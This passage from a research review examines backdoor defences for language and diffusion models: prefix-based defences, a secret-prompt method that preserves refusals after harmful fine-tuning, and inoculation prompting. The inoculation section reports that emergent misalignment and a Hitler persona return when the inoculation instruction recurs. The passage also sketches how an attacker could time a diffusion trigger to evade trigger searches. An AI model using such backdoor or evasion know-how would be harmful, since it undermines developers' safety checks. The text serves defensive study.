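The prefix works without labels, but it requires a smaller change to the answer than PDB's shift. PDB's model has to change its whole answer when the defensive trigger is present, whereas P2P's model could write the prefix and then continue with the attacker's text. The defence therefore depends on the model learning to follow the prefix with a good answer, even when the attacker's trigger is present. It helps that the harmless examples equal 20% to 30% of the data, while most of the attacks poisoned 2%.

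Zhao and colleagues tested these attacks mainly on 8-billion-parameter models. The figures below are averages over six attacks for classification tasks and five for mathematics.

| Task and model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Qwen-3 | 98.9% | 7.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3.1 | 99.9% | 7.8% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| News topics, Qwen-3 | 95.9% | 1.2% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
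| News topics, LLaMA-3.1 | 97.4% | 1.0% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 0.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 0.1% | 74.1% | 72.6% |

On a third classification task, customer reviews, the ASR was still 12% to 14% after the defence. Some of these successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model that is 92% accurate sometimes gives the attacker's label without any trigger.

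In summarization, P2P cut the attack success rate from 95.6% to 0.2% with Qwen-3 and from 91.4% to 1.2% with DeepSeek-R1. The summaries' overlap with the reference texts changed by less than 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the method works beyond classification, but it covers only one type of attack. The target in the mathematics test was always the answer 0.1, and none of these tasks required the model to refuse anything.

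Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that the attack success rate tends to zero, but the proof assumes its conclusion. They argue that the harmless trigger makes the model use only the new labels, so the attacker's target can't appear. But one of the new labels, 2, also means negative, so if the attacker wants a negative verdict, the model can still give it by outputting 2.

The defense also depends on where the harmless examples come from. The paper describes them in one place as a subset of the suspect data and in another as text that the developer generates or collects. A subset would contain some of the poison, so the model would see examples with both triggers and the attacker's answer, and learn to give that answer when both triggers are present. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these examples could be a security risk, and a careful developer would need to get them from a clean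 source.

Like PDB, P2P leaves the attacker's backdoor in the weights, so it suits a company that controls every prompt.

### A secret prompt that preserves refusals

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face another attack, in which a customer uploads a few harmful questions with helpful answers and the model stops refusing such questions altogether. This attack has no hidden trigger to find. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) plant a backdoor that triggers safe behaviour.

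The company must control both the fine-tuning and the prompts that the finished model receives, but it doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful. It writes a few safety examples, which are harmful questions paired with refusals, and puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each. It then trains the model on these and the customer's data together. Because only the safety examples contain the secret prompt, the model learns to associate it with refusing. After training, the company adds the prompt to every conversation without showing it to the customer.

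In the main test, the customer uploaded 100 harmful examples and the company added 11 safety examples. The ASR here is the share of harmful questions that the model answers without any of a list of refusal phrases:

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 safety examples, no secret prompt | 34.9% | 60.0% |
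| With 11 safety examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The secret prompt made the same 11 examples far more effective. It had little effect on ordinary ability, though the harmful fine-tuning did some damage. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a science test fell from 82.5% to 69.8% after the attack and was 69.2% with the defence. When the customer's data also included 1,000 examples of a real task, the defence reduced the ASR from 72% to 10.6% for summarising conversations and from 55.6% to 6.9% for writing database queries. Task scores fell from 0.48 to 0.46 and from 0.95 to 0.91, respectively.

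When Wang and colleagues removed the secret prompt from the Llama model after training, the ASR rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. The model still had the harmful behaviour, and the prompt was suppressing much of it, so the company has to keep the prompt in place. It also has to keep the prompt secret, because a customer who learned it could upload harmful examples that contain it and break the association. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer random tokens to a sentence that a customer might guess. Random tokens also worked slightly better, with an ASR of 3.6% compared with more than 7% for two meaningful prompts.

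### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reverse this arrangement in *Inoculation Prompting*. They tie the unwanted behaviour to an instruction used in training, then remove it after training.

Suppose every answer in a dataset is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and leaves it out when people use the model. When Tan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

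They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 1%, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the model a lot. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1, and training changes the model little.

To test the method against a backdoor, Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the user's prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model trained on this data gave harmful answers when the trigger was present and normal ones otherwise.

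The developer can't know the trigger, so the instruction describes it in general terms. One version tells the model that it is malicious only when the user's prompt contains an unusual token. Another mentions only "unusual behaviour" in response to such a token. Both greatly weakened the trigger when the instruction was absent. Instructions that described the model as evil or unusual without mentioning a trigger weakened it much less. The main text shows these results only in a chart, without exact rates.

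The developer doesn't have to find the poisoned examples, but does have to guess that the data contains a backdoor and roughly what activates it. An instruction about an unusual token might not cover a trigger made of ordinary words, and this test used only one trigger. In separate tests without a backdoor, the method did not significantly reduce instruction-following scores. But it can interfere with wanted behaviour. GPT-4.1 used capitals less reliably after training with the Spanish instruction.

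The instruction also has to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, or it can't make that behaviour less surprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

### When the instruction comes back

Inoculation prompting confines the behaviour to a condition that the developer hopes won't recur, rather than removing it, and so creates a new trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how strong this trigger can be. The experiment trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona in response to a formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model also claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time in ordinary use. When the model was trained with the inoculation instruction "When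 roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", putting that instruction back after training made it claim to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

That instruction is harmless enough that a user could write something similar by chance, and the wording doesn't always have to match. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back harmful answers on other subjects.

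An invented word should be much less likely to recur. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an experiment that tied the unwanted behaviour to such a word. Three other prompts that didn't contain the word all increased the behaviour. English synonyms for the word often did too, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts can therefore miss what it will do in other contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts which brought the behaviour back most strongly tended to produce internal states close to those the original instruction produced. The developer knows that instruction, so they could look for risky prompts by measuring this similarity.

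Another approach, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), narrows the condition by adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the instruction, so the model has to learn to distinguish the instruction from text that merely resembles it. The developer needs to know which examples are clean, but usually doesn't when the poison is hidden. Even if the condition were perfectly narrow, anyone who learned the exact instruction could still use it as a trigger.

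## Do counter-backdoor defences generalise to new attacks?

A user who downloads a model doesn't know which attack to look for, and the attacker may have used one that nobody has published. But most results for counter-backdoor defences come from a few known attacks with familiar triggers. Theory gives the most reason to expect trigger searches for diffusion models to generalise, because every attack that puts its trigger in the starting noise faces the same constraint.

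### Why a search might work on an unfamiliar trigger

Elijah relies on the fact that a trigger, whatever it looks like, has to survive denoising. The network doesn't retain the noise it started from, so the attacker can't let the trigger fade before the target starts to appear.

Another reason for optimism is that the multiplier λ_t doesn't depend on the trigger, so the same values should also work for new trigger patterns.

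Some evidence also supports looking for signs of a backdoor in the early steps. For the BackdoorDM benchmark, Lin and colleagues compared neuron activity in a BadDiffusion model with and without the trigger. At the start of generation, some neurons in the first three convolutional layers were far more active with the trigger, but the difference gradually faded.

### Carrying the trigger without showing it

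Elijah and PureDiffusion look for the trigger in the network's output. An attacker has to keep the trigger in the noisy image, but could do so without it appearing in the output.

An attacker could modify BadDiffusion so that the noising process stops adding the trigger at step 950 of 1,000. With the noise schedule from PureDiffusion's 2024 experiments, a poisoned example contains 99% of the trigger at step 950. The last 50 steps add only ordinary noise and reduce this to about 60%. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds 60% of the trigger to the starting noise. For the first 50 denoising steps, the network only has to predict the noise, because the standard sampler scales the image back up and the trigger with it. λ_t is therefore zero over the whole range that the 2025 version of PureDiffusion searches.

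A search that assumed a λ_t of 0.5 would penalise the correct trigger. The refinement stage wouldn't help much, since its loss is low for any pattern the network ignores during those steps. TERD might do better because it also checks the cleanest 1% of steps.

This is only a calculation. An and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on Elijah and both failed, which suggests that such a backdoor may be harder to train than the calculation implies. But their attacks hid the shift only at the first step. TEMPO-Diffusion, a 2026 attack, introduces its trigger during a chosen window, which suggests that attackers can control the timing.

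Existing detectors of text triggers can perform poorly when they focus on different denoising steps from the ones an attack disturbs. In their tests of Backdoor Sentinel, Wang and colleagues included NaviT2I, a detector that relies mainly on neuron activity at the first denoising step. Its accuracy was 93.9% on the text version of VillanDiffusion but 52.7% on an attack that uses DreamBooth, a technique for personalising image models. They found that the DreamBooth attack disturbs the noise predictions mostly at middle and later steps.

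### Does λ_t depend on the attack?

λ_t still depends on the type of attack and, in PureDiffusion's formula for TrojDiff, on the attacker's choice of γ. The defender therefore has to guess both before the search begins.

For TrojDiff, defenders don't even agree on whether the multiplier is zero. Mo and colleagues list the trigger's coefficient in the training loss as zero, while Truong and Le derive a positive value. Both start from the same noising process, and the disagreement comes down to which part of the program removes the trigger. Leaving out the fresh noise, a denoising step can have the form

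x_{t−1} = (1/sqrt(α_t)) · (x_t − ((1−α_t)/sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ − r_t δ)

where r_t is the amount of trigger that the sampler subtracts by itself. TrojDiff's noising step added k_t(1−γ)δ, so the network's output and the sampler together have to remove that much. The network's share is therefore

λ_t = (k_t(1−γ) − r_t) · sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t)

If r_t is zero, the formula reduces to Truong and Le's. If the sampler removes all of the trigger, λ_t is zero, as in Mo and colleagues' work. With γ at 0.6, the first denoising step has to remove about 0.4% of the trigger. The sampler multiplies the network's output by only 0.02, so the network would have to output 20% of the trigger to do this alone. If the sampler removes that 0.4% instead, the network doesn't need to output any of the trigger.

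TrojDiff has its own sampler, which subtracts the trigger, so zero is the right value for the network. Truong and Le's formula would hold only for a version of the attack that worked with the standard sampler.

Yet with difficult triggers, PureDiffusion did better against TrojDiff than against the other two attacks. Its refinement stage may have made up for the wrong value. Truong and Le tested the two stages separately but didn't break the results down by attack. The TrojDiff result supports the method but not the theory behind λ_t.

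### PureDiffusion's detection results

Truong and Le tested detection on 100 benign models and 200 backdoored ones, mainly with CIFAR-10. They divided the triggers into default ones from the original attacks, such as the grey box and the small stop sign, and difficult ones that they chose themselves, such as warning signs and the larger stop sign. All figures are percentages:

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy, default triggers | Accuracy, difficult triggers | Backdoored models caught, difficult triggers | Clean models cleared, difficult triggers |
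|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 75.0 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 97.5 | 41.2 | 11.7 | 100 |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 100 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 57.9 | 38.2 | 15.9 | 82.8 |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 95.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 100 |
| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion | 100 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 27.7 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 68.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 91.3 | 32.6 | 5.8 | 86.2 |
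| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 95.7 |

Two thirds of the models had a backdoor, so labelling every model as backdoored would give 66.7% accuracy. With difficult triggers, Elijah scored below this on all three attacks, and TERD scored below it on two. TERD's errors were mostly missed backdoors. Against BadDiffusion, it classified every clean model correctly but detected only about one in eight backdoored models.

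PureDiffusion was much more robust, but against VillanDiffusion it missed nearly a quarter of the backdoored models. At these rates, if 1% of the models on a download site had VillanDiffusion backdoors with difficult triggers, about 85% of PureDiffusion's alarms would be false.

It isn't clear what makes a trigger difficult. Against VillanDiffusion, TERD detected 88.9% of the models with default triggers and 5.8% of those with difficult ones, although the triggers it recovered were about equally far from the attacker's in both groups (27.5 and 26.8). PureDiffusion also detected fewer of the models with difficult triggers, even though the triggers it recovered were closer to the attacker's in that group (17.7, compared with 25.5 for default triggers).

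Truong and Le picked the difficult triggers to challenge existing defences, and ran Elijah and TERD with the settings from their original papers. They don't explain how they chose PureDiffusion's settings. If they tuned those settings on the same triggers, PureDiffusion had an advantage over the other two. The results show that Elijah and TERD can fail badly on triggers outside their original tests, but are weaker evidence that PureDiffusion would succeed on triggers chosen by someone else.

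The clean models are another possible source of bias. Truong and Le downloaded them from Hugging Face but trained the backdoored ones with the attackers' code. The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to backdoors, and a detector could pick up on those differences. Fine-tuning some clean models with the same code on unpoisoned data would have ruled this out.

Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. A clean model has no trigger, so its result shouldn't depend on which set of triggers the attacker used. But PureDiffusion correctly identified all the clean models as clean in the default VillanDiffusion test and 95.7% in the difficult one. If each of the 100 clean models was tested once, the percentage should also be a whole number. The figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention this.

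### Faint backdoors, several targets and triggers that resemble noise

Truong and Le also varied the poisoning rate from 10% to 50%, with the small stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target. At around 10%, Elijah and TERD had trouble recovering a working trigger, while the trigger PureDiffusion recovered still had a fairly high ASR. All three methods improved as the rate rose.

This test covers trigger inversion but not detection. The 10% rate is also not especially low, since Mo and colleagues tested TERD at rates down to 2% and found every backdoor. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Mo and colleagues used standard triggers, and a recovered trigger can be good enough for detection without reliably producing the target. But PureDiffusion has no reported results between 2% and 10%, where a backdoor can exist but is weak.

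Two further tests looked at attacks that should defeat one of PureDiffusion's two checks. In the first, the backdoor had three targets, which makes the generated images less alike. In the second, the attacker limited the trigger's size so that it resembled ordinary noise. The table gives the percentages of backdoored models caught and clean models cleared:

| Check | Three targets: caught / cleared | Trigger resembling noise: caught / cleared |
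|---|---|---|
| Similarity of generated images | 52.5 / 93.2 | 96.5 / 98.2 |
| Distance of τ from ordinary noise | 97.1 / 98.8 | 23.7 / 92.9 |
| Either check | 97.9 / 98.9 | 97.0 / 99.2 |

Each check did badly against the attack designed to evade it, but the other check made up for the failure. However, the last row can't be right if the method works as described. Truong and Le treat a model as backdoored when at least one check flags it, so a clean model has to pass both. The combination therefore can't clear more clean models than the stricter check does alone, which is 93.2% in the first test and 92.9% in the second. Accuracy would then be at most 96.4% and 95.6%, instead of the reported 98.3% and 97.8%. That accuracy is still good, but the false alarm rate would be at least about 7% instead of about 1%. Truong and Le may have used different thresholds for the combined test.

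The result for three targets is also better than the image check should allow. If τ produced each target equally often, two thirds of the image pairs would show different pictures. Assuming the targets differ from one another as much as ordinary images do, the images would vary about two thirds as much as ordinary ones. The check requires them to vary at most a fifth as much, so τ would have to produce the same target about nine times out of ten. The check still caught half of the models, so the search probably often found a pattern that favoured one target. In an attack on a whole class of images, as in TrojDiff, there would be no single target for the search to settle on.

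An attacker could also use both tricks at once, but Truong and Le don't report testing this. If the two checks missed backdoors independently, at the rates in the table, together they would catch about 64% of the models.

### What other researchers have found

BackdoorDM tests four defences, including Elijah and TERD but not PureDiffusion. TERD separated clean from triggered noise perfectly for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which confirms its original results on detecting triggered inputs. But the benchmark used a grey box or a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, so it doesn't test Truong and Le's finding that TERD fails on more complex triggers.

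Lin and colleagues also used Elijah to repair models attacked in four ways. The error in the table is the mean squared error between the triggered output and the target, so a large increase means that the trigger no longer works:

| Attack | Error before the repair | Change in error | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | +0.34 | +0.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | +0.13 | +1.5 |
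| TrojDiff | 0.07 | +0.04 | +11.7 |
| Invisible trigger | 0.095 | 0.00 | −39.3 |

Elijah worked well against BadDiffusion, which its designers had in mind, but had little effect on TrojDiff. It had no effect on the invisible-trigger backdoor from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*. That 2024 paper had already reported this failure, and the benchmark independently confirms it. The repair did improve that model's ordinary images, lowering the FID from 58.2 to about 19, close to the scores of the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff models. Elijah may have recovered a useless trigger, so that only the clean-image part of its training had any effect.

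The attack reproduced the target least accurately of the four, and its model had an FID of 58, which a user who checked would probably have rejected. It also took eight times as long to train as BadDiffusion.

PureDiffusion has less outside evidence. Wang and colleagues mention it in their 2026 review of earlier defences, but don't include it in their experiments, which compare their own detector with other defences on text triggers. The clearest test on a new attack comes from Truong and Le, who developed PureDiffusion. Their 2026 TooBad attack evaded it every time. Since they know the defence so well, this shows what an informed attacker can do but doesn't establish how often PureDiffusion would fail against attacks in general.

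Defensive backdoors for classifiers have been tested more broadly. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested about 15 defences against five attacks on three datasets, using each defence's default settings. One was PDB, whose inventors had reported an average ASR of 0.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PDB still reduced the ASR to 1% or less for simple patches, but the average over all attacks and networks was 21% to 37%, depending on the poisoning rate. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images unchanged, was much harder to stop. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, PDB didn't finish within ten hours.

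Abad and colleagues acknowledge that testing with default settings may underestimate how well some defences work. PDB's trouble with ImageNet seems to be mainly due to computing time, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that a defensive trigger doesn't override every kind of attack.

### Can a defender tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can detect backdoors in general, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature.

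They demonstrate this by pasting hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A classifier trained on these images is more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contains a hat, so the hat works as a trigger. But cats in hats are plausible pictures with correct labels, and a clean dataset might contain many of them. A detector that flagged them would also have to flag other unusual features that occur naturally.

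An attacker may not even have to alter the data, because classifiers can learn links that work like backdoors without anyone planting them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer".

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, but an attacker could use a large hat as the trigger.

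Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They write g(k) for the model's average performance on examples with a feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. If some natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

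A defender who has only a finished model can't use this method, because it requires the training data and repeated training. The argument still applies in part, because nothing in the weights marks a link between input and output as malicious or innocent.

The defender has an advantage, however, when the trigger is in the starting noise. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument depends on nobody being able to describe the distribution of natural images precisely, but the developer chose the distribution of starting noise and so knows it exactly. Unlike a hat in an ordinary photograph, a stop sign essentially never appears in standard normal noise by chance. Once TERD has recovered a good approximation of the trigger, it can therefore detect triggered inputs without knowing anything about images.

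This doesn't make the search easier. PureDiffusion still has to assume that the attacker adds one fixed pattern and that the network's output contains roughly the expected multiple of it. The ambiguity can also return if the target is an ordinary class of images, because the starting noise influences what a clean model draws. Some patterns may make horses more likely without any attack, so a pattern that produces varied horses and closely resembles noise may not be suspicious, unlike one that always produces the same cat.

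With text triggers, the defender has no such advantage, because nobody can fully describe the prompts that people might write.

The argument also matters less for removal than for detection. If adding a particular pattern to the noise always produces an offensive picture, a user will want to remove that behaviour whether or not someone planted it.

### What would a convincing test look like?

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading conferences. About 73% tested their defence on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and around 20% used ImageNet. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Their recommendations include testing on varied data and models, using attacks that are stealthy in different ways, reporting results without any attack, and repeating runs. They also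 want researchers to put equal effort into tuning each defence they compare.

For a method such as PureDiffusion, these recommendations suggest the following changes:

| Part of the test | Truong and Le's 2025 test | A more convincing test |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | chosen by the defence's designers | drawn at random from a large pool before anyone runs a search |
| Attacks | three known families | also triggers that vary between inputs, act late or are nearly invisible |
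| Poisoning rates | 10% to 50%, inversion only | 2% upwards, including detection |
| Clean models | downloaded | also fine-tuned with the attackers' code but no poison |
| Data | mainly CIFAR-10 | also larger images and latent diffusion models |
| Adaptive attacks | each aimed at one check | aimed at both checks and the search itself |

The person running the defence shouldn't know which attack the models contain. If PureDiffusion needs a separate search for each of three attack families, the test should count the false alarms from all three. At the 4.3% false-alarm rate from the VillanDiffusion test, three independent searches would wrongly flag about 12% of clean models.

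The trigger searches also need repeating from different random starts. When Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on the same task, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. A real defender may run a trigger search only once, so the worst run matters as much as the average.

The number of models tested also matters. With no false alarms among 100 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. In the BackdoorDM tests, planting a BadDiffusion backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model took 67 minutes. If fine-tuning a clean model takes about as long, 3,000 of them would need around 140 days on one graphics card, less than the 170 days of computing that Abad and colleagues' experiments required. Researchers could share the finished models so that they wouldn't have to be trained again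 for each new defence.
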